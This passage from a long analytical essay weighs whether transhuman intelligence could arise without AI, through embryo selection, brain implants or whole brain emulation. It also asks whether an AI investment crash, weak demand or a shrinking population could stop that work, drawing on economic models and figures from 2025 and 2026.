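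Actual polygenic scores are much less accurate. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's critique, published scores explain 4.9 percent of the variation in IQ, and any score built by the standard method could explain at most 14 percent, which would yield about 6 points. The critique compares this with the average difference of 8 points between one person's results on two tests taken a month apart. An older analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, assumed that common variants account for a third of the variation and calculated a ceiling of 9 points.

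Companies already sell such predictions. Live Science (2026) lists Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus as providers of polygenic embryo selection. Nucleus announced its $5,999 service in June 2025, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. In September 2026 the company described a model that accounts for about 19 percent of the variation in intelligence, based on tests with siblings. Nucleus expects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos, which Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* notes is the gap between the best and the worst. The best embryo would be 7.2 points above the average one, almost exactly what the formula gives.

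| Predictor | Share of variation in IQ | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores, 2022 | 4.9% | 3.6 points |
| Ceiling in the geneticist's critique | 14% | 6.1 points |
| Nucleus's model, 2026 | 19% | 7.1 points |
| Perfect, if genes account for half | 50% | 11.5 points |
| Perfect, if genes account for four fifths | 80% | 14.6 points |

Measurement error may explain why Nucleus's figure is above the critique's ceiling. Genetic studies often rely on short tests. The UK Biobank, a large British health study, uses a test with 13 questions, and people's scores on two sittings correlate at only about 0.6. This noise hides part of the effect of genes, so the ceiling for actual ability may be above 20 percent.

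In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog, the National Advertising Division, found that Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its embryo screening, including for IQ, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog doubted that the company could tell which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult, and the arithmetic supports that doubt. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, a score as accurate as Nucleus's picks the more intelligent of two siblings about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

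The medical profession is sceptical too. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use, and it considers choosing traits such as intelligence to be outside reproductive medicine. The genetics researcher Porneso (2026) notes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that scientists disagree among themselves. Nobody has observed the predicted gains in adults, because Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen with a polygenic score only in 2021.

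Even with a perfect predictor, one round of selection wouldn't produce a transhuman intelligence, because a gain of 11 or 15 points is well within the normal range. But if selection raised a group's average IQ by 7 points, the share of the group above 145 would rise about fourfold, from 1 in 740 to 1 in 180. The additional people of exceptional ability could speed up research on the other routes, but only after they had grown up.

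### Repeated selection and gene editing

Much larger gains would need many rounds of selection. In iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009, scientists choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. Repeating this process would produce several generations in the laboratory before anyone is born. Shulman and Bostrom estimated gains of up to 65 IQ points from five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos, and up to 130 from ten rounds. With a genetic score as accurate as Nucleus's, the same calculation gives about 80 points for ten rounds. IQ scores that high have no settled meaning, because a test only ranks people against one another, but a person 130 points above average would be far beyond anyone who has lived.

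Selection can push a trait well beyond its original range. Between 1957 and 2005, breeders more than quadrupled the weight that meat chickens reach at eight weeks. Human DNA probably holds enough variation for a similar change in intelligence. Suppose that intelligence depends on 10,000 variants with equal effects, each at 50% frequency. People would carry an average of 10,000 of the 20,000 possible favourable copies, with a standard deviation of 71. If genes account for half the variation in IQ, each extra favourable copy adds about 0.15 points, and a person with all of them would be 1,500 points above average. Nobody expects the effects to keep adding up that far, but if the gains stopped at 50 or 100 points, a lack of variation probably would not be the reason.

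Other problems could stop them much sooner. Researchers measure the effects of gene variants in ordinary people, and some combinations that never occur naturally may do harm. Many variants in a score are only markers that lie near the causal ones, and each new generation weakens the link between them. The effects are also poorly understood. One analysis discussed in the geneticist's critique found a correlation of −0.59 between genes' effect on a person's own IQ and the same genes' apparent effect when only the parents carry them. If this result is real, selected people might pass on less of their advantage to their children than breeders would expect. The geneticist suspects a hidden flaw in the data instead.

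The main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. Biologists have bred healthy mice from eggs grown this way, but by 2025 attempts with human cells had produced only immature cells. The mouse results suggest that the obstacle is unlikely to be permanent.

Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. Earlier methods cut both strands of the DNA, which can damage whole chromosomes. Base editing changes single letters without such a cut, and Moran reports in *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome* that researchers at Columbia University have used it on human embryos without causing that damage. In 2025 doctors used a customised base-editing treatment to cure a baby of a potentially lethal genetic disorder, according to The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing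 raise more questions* (2026).

Correcting one faulty gene is much easier than raising intelligence. In the simple model with 10,000 variants, a gain of 15 points takes about 100 edits, and a gain of 100 points takes nearly 700. Each edit risks an unintended change elsewhere. Editors would also need to know exactly which variants cause the effect, whereas markers are enough for a polygenic score.

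Ten rounds of selection in the laboratory, at six months each, would take five years, and the resulting child would need another 25 years to become a researcher. Without laboratory-grown eggs and sperm, each round would last a human generation, so ten rounds would take about 250 years, which would delay this route but not block it.

Single-round selection is available now but is too weak to produce transhuman intelligence, and repeated selection and large-scale editing each lack an essential technique. If those techniques are developed and the gains add up as expected, this route could produce transhuman intelligence without AI. A fertility clinic and a DNA sequencer cost a tiny fraction of what a large data centre does, so a much poorer world could still afford them if it kept the skills.

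### Brain implants

Implants have mostly given people ordinary abilities they had lost or never had. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical pulses that stimulate the nerve of the inner ear. They let many deaf people follow speech, but they don't match a healthy ear. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues described an implant that let a woman who could no longer speak clearly produce 62 words a minute, by decoding her brain activity as she tried to move her mouth. The next year Nicholas Card and colleagues reported that a similar device decoded about 97 percent of a patient's words correctly, with a vocabulary of 125,000. By September 2025 twelve people had implants from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which let them control computers by thought.

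These devices work because the patient's brain still does all the thinking. It chooses the words and sends commands to the muscles, and the implant replaces the broken link between brain and muscles. A healthy person already has that link and speaks at about 150 words a minute. A faster link wouldn't make anyone much more intelligent, because the speed of output rarely limits thought. A novelist who types 60 words a minute could type a 90,000-word novel in 25 hours, yet writing one usually takes months or years.

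An implant that improved thinking itself would be a different kind of device. The closest result so far concerns memory. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded brain activity in epilepsy patients when they remembered something correctly, then stimulated the same area with similar patterns. The patients' performance on memory tests improved by about a third. But many people with epilepsy have memory problems, and nobody has shown that the method can raise a healthy person's memory above the normal range. Improving reasoning would be harder still, because researchers don't know which patterns of activity correspond to a better idea.

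Current implants also reach very few of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. The best electrodes record several thousand at once. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, recording every neuron at once would take about another 170 years. An implant might need far fewer to be useful, but nobody knows how many or which ones.

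Alternatively, the implant could connect the brain to a computer that does part of the thinking. The combined system could be transhuman, but its extra ability would come from the computer's software, so this approach fails if AI fails. A person can already consult an AI model through a screen, and an implant would mostly save time. Linking several brains directly would avoid the need for AI, but nobody knows how to translate one person's thoughts into activity that another person's brain can use. We have the electronics to restore lost functions but lack the knowledge needed for enhancement. Implants are therefore the weakest of these routes and are unlikely to produce transhuman intelligence without AI.

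### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation runs a scanned brain's structure as a computer program. The program must reproduce the brain's internal workings, not just its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make something up, whereas a true emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

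The work has four main steps:

1. Researchers record the activity of neurons in a living brain.
2. After death, they preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
3. Software traces every neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes.
4. Programmers build a model from the resulting wiring diagram, adjust it to match the recorded activity, and run it with a real or simulated body.

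Biologists published the wiring diagram of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986. In 2024 an international consortium completed one for an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 another group mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, about a five-hundredth of the whole. The sample contained some 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. The group had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so its data set is one of the few that combine structure and function.

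A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron fell from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, or about 7 percent of the world's yearly output. Another 165-fold fall would bring the cost to about $52 billion, roughly a quarter of the projected price of the leading AI supercomputer of 2030. Human neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a fish larva, so the true cost would be higher.

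Storage is a similar problem. Images of one cubic millimetre of human brain, published in 2024, take up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain, at about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would take up 1.7 million petabytes. Researchers could reduce this by tracing neurons as they scan and then deleting the images, but they could not go back and check for details they had missed.

The worm C. elegans is the best evidence that a wiring diagram isn't enough to emulate a brain. Forty years after its wiring diagram was published, models based on it reproduce only particular behaviours. Fly models can also reproduce the known behaviour of certain circuits. But electron microscope images reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a neuron fires. No one has recorded every pulse from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and the problem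 of working out what a neuron does from its structure alone is still unsolved.

Even a very close simulation of a brain has to start from the right state, and measuring that state is the hard part. Zanichelli and colleagues also point out that nobody knows which details matter, though they may include supporting cells, hormones and the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. They propose collecting complete data from worms, zebrafish larvae and flies to learn what an accurate emulation requires before anyone pays for a mammal emulation. If that works, the remaining problems would mostly be about scale. If it fails even for the worm, emulating a human brain could take far more effort than the mapping costs suggest.

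Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. Slow progress by so small a group is weak evidence of what a large one could do. At $200,000 per person, employing 5,000 people full-time would cost $1 billion a year, although their microscopes and computers would cost more. Because the field is so small, losing a few laboratories in a recession could set it back by years.

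Emulations would have to reach transhuman intelligence by running fast and in large numbers. Existing chips may already perform enough arithmetic for this, but memory and the links between chips are tighter limits, and the first human emulations might run slower than the brains they copy.

The fast chips and automatic neuron tracing needed for brain emulation already exist, and mapping a whole mouse brain is probably near, but there is still no way to infer a brain's function from its structure. Emulation could reach transhuman intelligence without human-level AI, although it relies on narrower AI to trace neurons. It would also need many of the same chips as AI, so a world that permanently lost its advanced chip factories would probably lose both AI and emulation, but it could still select embryos.

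## Investment: whether a crash or weak demand could end the work

The chip factories and data centres that AI and brain emulation need cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2026 private companies pay for nearly all of them, hoping to profit. If the profit doesn't come, lenders and shareholders will stop funding them. The thesis holds only if this would interrupt the work without ending it.

### Why people keep paying

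Vinge's argument that competition keeps automation going amounts to a rule. A company or government will pay for an advance if

p × V > c,

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is the value of the advantage it would bring, and c is the cost. Vinge thought V so large that work towards the singularity would continue even if every government feared the result. V also depends on what rivals do. A bank that is content with its old software has to replace it once its competitors have replaced theirs.

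The rule explains why no competitor would stop while the others continue, but it explains less about a crash, in which all of them lose their funding together. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) raises a different objection, treating inevitability as a belief about history that no technical evidence can settle. Fisher and Severini trace this belief to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In their view, companies and states race because they believe that general AI is coming, and if it does come, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it would.

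This objection counts more against the word "inevitable" than against the thesis, which is only that people will have the means. But it also exposes a weakness in the incentive argument, because V is a guess about the future that investors can revise within a week.

Some technologies have stalled because too few people would pay for them. AT&T began selling the Picturephone, a video telephone, in 1970 and attracted only a few hundred subscribers. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976, but only 14 entered airline service, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since 2003. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, gives space launches as another example. Putting a kilogram into low orbit cost $5,000 to $10,000 in 1980 and still did when he spoke.

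Two of these stalls have ended. Video calls became routine once people owned phones and computers with cameras. Launch prices fell after a large customer guaranteed demand, one of the remedies Vinge had proposed. In 2008 NASA promised SpaceX $1.6 billion for 12 cargo flights, and launches on the company's Falcon 9 rocket later sold for about $2,700 per kilogram of capacity. Supersonic travel is still stalled because ordinary jets are good enough for most passengers.

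Demand for AI could similarly stop short of transhuman intelligence, since a company that wants its invoices processed doesn't need an AI more capable than the ablest humans. But so far, buyers in many industries have wanted better AI. The research they pay for adds to the total effort, whether or not anyone intends to build a transhuman mind.

### Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams

In the same 2007 talk, Vinge described how demand could fail. He still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but he imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which it doesn't arrive. In this scenario, programmers can't make use of increasingly powerful hardware, and large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Some failures are dangerous. Human controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic air traffic system could bring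 a dozen to the same point at the same time.

Customers then stop wanting better hardware because nobody can exploit it, so manufacturers improve it more slowly. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, ends even though no physical limit is near. Materials research also stagnates, partly because it relied on each new generation of computers. People end up with superb entertainment and huge databases that no program can use properly, and in 2040 ageing enthusiasts are still waiting for the singularity.

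Vinge (2005) had expressed the central idea as a formula in which software effectiveness grows at best with the logarithm of hardware effectiveness. At that rate, each doubling of hardware effectiveness would add the same amount to software effectiveness. The eleventh doubling would improve software by 10 percent and the forty-first by only 2.5 percent, so at some point customers would no longer pay for another doubling.

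The first symptom was visible by 2007. The Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) mentions failed projects at the FBI, the American tax service and air traffic control. The FBI had abandoned a case-file system after spending about $170 million on it. Large projects still fail, and automatic systems sometimes fail on a large scale. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights.

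The later symptoms have not appeared. The chipmaker Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, more than double that of a year earlier, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) found strong growth in Alphabet's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. Moore's law has slowed, but for physical reasons, and customers were waiting for chips as it did. Developers also found a use for at least one enormous database, the text of the web, by training language models on it.

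Vinge's scenario doesn't describe the two decades since his talk, but it could still happen. If new models stopped being more useful to customers, orders for chips would fall long before chips reached their physical limits. Vinge didn't think the halt would necessarily be permanent. He sketched three futures that might follow it: nuclear war, a long golden age, and repeated disasters and recoveries, which he thought more plausible than the golden age. He found it reasonable that late in the golden age, tens of thousands of years from now, "at some point the species would become something greater".

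### The boom of 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned spending for the year at $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion in October, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.63 percent of US output a year, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took.

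AI companies' revenue is growing even faster, but from a much smaller base. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in about $400 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that grows with the company's value. Its operating loss was $693 million. OpenAI used $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter on revenue of $5.7 billion, and expects no profit before 2029 or 2030.

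Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic's draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion in computing commitments over about a decade, and the company can't cancel roughly 80 percent of them. OpenAI has committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

The cloud companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits. Capital spending now takes about 94 percent of the cash from their operations, up from 40 percent in 2023. The four companies and Oracle have borrowed $326 billion this year, three times as much as last year. Further obligations, such as promises to rent data centres that other firms borrow money to build, don't appear as debt. The European Central Bank counted more than $4 trillion of these obligations at eight companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom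 and subprime bubbles'*.

By a rough calculation, a $730 billion investment made in one year must bring in nearly $140 billion a year at first, after electricity and wages, to break even. This assumes that half the money goes on chips that last five years and half on buildings and power equipment that last twenty. These assets would initially lose about $91 billion of value a year, and interest at 6.5 percent would add $47 billion. The next year's spending would need a similar return.

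People who see a bubble doubt that such profits will come. The ECB warned in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that share prices rest on "very ambitious earnings expectations". Chipmakers finance some of their customers, so it is hard to tell how much those customers would buy with their own money. Carollo, Crane and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on productivity appears small so far. Wachter and Wachter conclude in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their investment.

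In mid-November the Nasdaq index fell 10 percent in a week, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. The analyst Dan Ives called this a panic, and share futures rebounded sharply the following Monday. Croucher points out that the cloud companies' earnings have so far broadly matched expectations, and that AI can thrive even if many of the companies financing it fail. The second point matters most here because the thesis doesn't depend on whether investors get their money back.

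### What the boom adds to the economy

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumed that three quarters of this went on imports, which add nothing to American output. The buildout had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the accompanying rise in share prices. If both reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, but there would be no recession.

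The economist Menzie Chinn reaches a similar view in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). Lower imports would offset much of the lost investment, so most of the damage would come from households spending less because they felt poorer. People spend about 2.7 cents less for each dollar of stock wealth they lose. A lasting $4 trillion loss would cut spending by about $108 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of GDP. Chinn adds that a disorderly fall could do more harm by increasing uncertainty.

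Taiwan and South Korea are more exposed than the United States because they supply the equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Their exposure matters more for AI than the effect on American output, since they make most of the advanced chips and memory. Still, if Furman's estimate is roughly right, the economy would still be rich enough after an AI crash to pay for another attempt.

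### How a crash would unfold

A crash would probably start with the companies that depend most on outside money. Lenders would refuse to refinance their debts, and some AI developers would miss payments on their computing contracts. Some data-centre owners would then default too, because even a contract that can't be cancelled is worth little when the tenant is bankrupt. Builders would abandon unfinished sites. Chip orders would fall, and manufacturers would postpone new factories. Developers would give up their largest training runs and lay off researchers whose work was unlikely to produce sales soon. Global Rift predicts that the industry will be tested in 2027 and 2028, when many debts and computing contracts fall due together.

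The chips would still work if their owners went bankrupt. A chip that cost $34,000 draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity costs about $1,400, or 4 percent of the chip's price. Creditors would have good reason to sell such chips cheaply, and the buyers could offer computing at prices the bankrupt owners could not have matched.

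Trained models are files that people can copy at almost no cost, and anyone can already download some good ones, along with descriptions of the methods behind them. Skilled people would be harder to keep, because many would find other work after a crash, and much of what they know about very large training runs is unpublished. If nobody could afford such runs, they would gradually lose their skills.

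Chips also wear out or become obsolete, after about five years on the earlier assumption. If manufacturers stopped making them entirely, few of today's chips would still be running in the early 2030s. But a complete stop is unlikely while customers are paying for AI services. If production fell to 3 million H100-equivalents a year, a quarter of the 2025 rate, the stock would settle at about 15 million, almost as many as were running at the end of 2025.

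Those customers could also pay for a recovery. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $68 billion a year. If a crash cut this by three quarters and the company spent a quarter of the rest on research, its research budget would still be more than $4 billion a year. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train, about a fortieth of that. Revenue could fall further, because nearly a quarter of it comes from two customers. But armed forces would still want better AI, and they don't need to make a profit.

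### Earlier crashes

AI research has lost much of its funding twice before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that the field had achieved little of what it had promised, and Britain ended support for it at all but a few universities. The next year the American defence agency DARPA cancelled a $3 million-a-year grant for speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University. Funding recovered around 1980, when companies began to buy expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by specialists. In 1987 cheaper general-purpose computers destroyed the market for specialised AI machines, which had been worth about half a billion dollars, and DARPA cut its AI spending again.

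Researchers continued on small budgets. In a 1974 thesis, Paul Werbos described backpropagation, which developers still use to train neural networks. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a network that read handwritten digits. Neural networks became popular in 2012, when one that ran on two video-game graphics cards won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The field took about seven years to recover from the first collapse, and neural networks took about 25 to recover from the second.

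Throughout both of those slumps, gamers and office workers paid for better chips, including graphics cards, and AI researchers benefited at no extra cost. AI now accounts for much of the demand for the most advanced chips, so a crash would also slow hardware progress.

Railways are a better guide to what happens when people overbuild expensive infrastructure. During Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, investment peaked at about 7 percent of national income, nearly three times the share of GDP that Americans now spend on data centres and their equipment. Railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built roughly a third of the lines Parliament authorised. Even so, the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to more than 6,000 in 1850.

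The dot-com crash followed a similar course. The Nasdaq fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't regain its peak until 2015. Telecommunications companies went bankrupt, and much of the optical fibre they had laid stayed unused for years. Yet the share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half in 2000 to about two thirds in 2005.

These examples support the thesis, although people tend to remember the crashes that were followed by a recovery. Rails and fibre also stayed usable through many years of weak demand, which chips would not. A long AI slump would therefore destroy more of what the boom had built, and the recovery would have to start with new hardware.

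### If spending grows more slowly

Spending could also keep rising at a lower rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how long this would delay growth in METR's 50 percent time horizon. Their model has two equations. In the first,

Y = F(A × C),

the time horizon Y depends on training computation C, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A. In the second,

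dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

the pace at which algorithms improve depends on the computation E that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ says how much extra experiments help, and a larger β means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better.

From 2019 to 2025, computation and the time horizon both grew exponentially at steady rates. Given these equations, their growth rates must be proportional, so if computation grows half as fast, the horizon does too. To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of two language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each doubling of training computation multiplied the horizon by roughly the same factor, though the gains levelled off somewhat at the top. On this measure, Vinge's logarithmic formula was too pessimistic.

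They then applied OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, models would reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2029, but the slowdown delays this to 2033. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR also expected limits on computation to slow progress, but thought more work on algorithms would make up for part of the loss. Time horizons have since grown faster than the old trend, so the dates are probably too late, but the lengths of the delays are still a useful guide.

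If computation stopped growing altogether, the proportional rule would imply no progress at all. But that rule is a long-run approximation. With E held constant, the second equation gives

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + βgt)^(1/β),

where g is the rate at which algorithms were improving when growth stopped. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, which makes g about 1.25. If β is 1, ten years of constant computation would improve algorithms 13.5-fold, which used to take about two years. Progress would be far slower, but it would have no upper limit.

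The main version of the model assumes that computation, not labour, limits research, so it excludes the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. If they can, the delays would be shorter.

### If automation destroys its own market

In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work until "true technological unemployment" arrived. This could end investment in AI before anyone had built a transhuman mind, because displaced workers would have less to spend and companies' sales would fall.

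The wages that companies save become profits or lower prices. Demand falls only if the people who receive the money spend less of it than the workers would have. If automation moved 10 percent of national income from wages to profits, and owners spent or invested only 45 cents of each dollar where workers would have spent 95, demand would fall by 5 percent of national income. That would be a severe slump, since American output fell by about 4 percent in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Governments could prevent much of it by taxing profits and paying the money out to households, though they might not act in time.

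So far there is little sign of such a slump. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effects on the labour market were small and mixed, and Furman describes an American economy near full employment with inflation above target. The scenario also requires AI that can already do a large share of human work, and a slump wouldn't remove that ability. Governments and profitable companies could still use the machines for research, and idle machines would be cheap to rent.

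### The threshold test for each course

To compare the economic courses, we assume for each one that transhuman intelligence needs ten more years of work at the 2026 level of effort, though nobody knows the true figure.

| Course | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| Effort stays at the 2026 level | 10 years |
| A correction cuts effort by 30 percent for three years | 10.9 years |
| A crash cuts effort by 80 percent, and it recovers evenly over ten years | 14 years |
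| Demand keeps failing, so five years of full effort alternate with five at a quarter | about 14 years |
| Effort halves permanently | 20 years |
| Effort falls permanently to 5 percent | 200 years |
| Effort halves every five years for ever | never |

Work that needs a lot of money at once could also fail after a crash. But a two-thirds cut in spending would only return the four cloud companies to about $250 billion a year, roughly what they spent in 2024. Even after an 80 percent cut, they would together spend nearly $150 billion a year, which would add up to the $200 billion projected for the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 in less than a year and a half.

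Only the last course in the table prevents transhuman intelligence, because its total effort never exceeds about seven years' worth. A market crash alone is unlikely to make effort shrink for ever, since falling prices eventually attract new buyers. Japanese shares took 34 years to regain their 1989 peak, but Japan kept making chips and robots throughout. Effort would keep shrinking only if something reduced it in each new generation, such as a falling population or ideas that become ever harder to find.

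## Long stagnation: harder ideas and shrinking populations

Research effort can shrink in every generation if each generation has fewer people, and the same effort can achieve less if researchers have already made the easier discoveries. Harder discoveries alone would only slow research, but a population that fell forever would limit how much people could ever discover. That limit would be lower if discoveries also got harder.

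### Ideas that take more researchers

The best-known evidence that discoveries get harder comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They split the growth rate of a technology into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

If research productivity stayed constant, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. The number of researchers is estimated here by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so spending on laboratory equipment counts as extra researchers.

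The paper's main example is Moore's law. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35 percent a year. The research effort behind it rose 18-fold, so by 2014 each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971. Estimates of this fall range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how broadly the industry's research spending is counted.

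Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the American economy had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s. To keep growing at the same rate, the country had to double its research effort every 13 years. In cancer research, each published clinical trial saved more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in 1985 but just over one in 2006. That figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, though, so discoveries in a young field can get easier before they get harder. A follow-up study that Nintil mentions found falling productivity outside the United States too.

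Some dispute the word "harder". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that 25 doublings make a chip about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling adds another 32 million times the original density, so it is no surprise that it takes far more people than the first. This is a fair objection to the word, but it doesn't change the arithmetic if doublings are what matter. For AI they probably are, since each doubling of training computation has multiplied METR's time horizon by about the same factor. A 2025 working paper, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, goes further, reporting that American firms' researchers have become more productive at generating patents and that growth has slowed for other reasons. Patents are a rough measure of ideas, but the finding makes the 41-fold figure less certain.

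A given improvement also makes further progress much harder in some fields than in others. Economists measure this with β, which is roughly the percentage by which research productivity falls when a technology gets 1 percent better. In the economy as a whole, research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year while overall productivity rose by about 1.5 percent, so β is more than 3. In chips, research productivity fell by 7 percent a year but density rose by 35 percent, so β is only 0.2. Chip research lost productivity quickly because chips improved so quickly, even though each improvement made the next only slightly harder.

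### Fishing in a pond nobody restocks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) uses this evidence to argue against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and those that remain are warier and live deeper. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Machines could cope better than people with the growing amount a researcher has to learn, but they would still face the harder problems that remain, because Thorstad considers this difficulty "a feature of problems, not agents".

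If β is 3, each 10 percent improvement takes a third more work than the one before. Three such improvements together take about four times as much work as the first alone. A thousandfold improvement requires more than seventy of them, and the last takes about a billion times as much work as the first. Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against his target, growth through several orders of magnitude, though he doesn't claim that such growth is physically impossible. He also accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". The first transhuman intelligence may need only research of that kind, at least in fields such as mathematics, where machines already compete with the best people.

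### When the population will start to fall

Thorstad also warns against assuming that fast growth will continue. He cites a 1960 calculation by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues that the world's population would become infinite in 2026 if its growth kept accelerating as it had been. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and demographers disagree about when it will peak.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80 percent chance that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. According to the research institute IISD, the UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself.

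The peak may come much sooner. In *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, Aris (2026) reports that economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect it in 2056. They calculate that world fertility is already too low to keep the population constant in the long run, which they write "has never happened before in our history as a species" (quoted in Pethokoukis).

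Once the decline starts, it could be fast. Rich countries average about 1.4 children per woman, according to Robin Hanson, quoted in Managerial Econ's *Declining fertility rates* (2023). At that rate, with 25 years to a generation, a population shrinks by about 1.4 percent a year. The UN projects that China, which has more researchers than any other country, will shrink from 1.4 billion people in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, or about 1 percent a year, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024).

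### Jones's ceiling on knowledge

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what a permanent decline would do to knowledge. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford and one of Bloom's co-authors. In his model, the population N shrinks at a constant rate η:

N(t) = N(0) × e^(−ηt).

Everyone has some chance of finding something new, so more people make more discoveries. But the more people already know, the harder it is to add the next percent. In a version that ignores duplicated work, knowledge A grows at the rate

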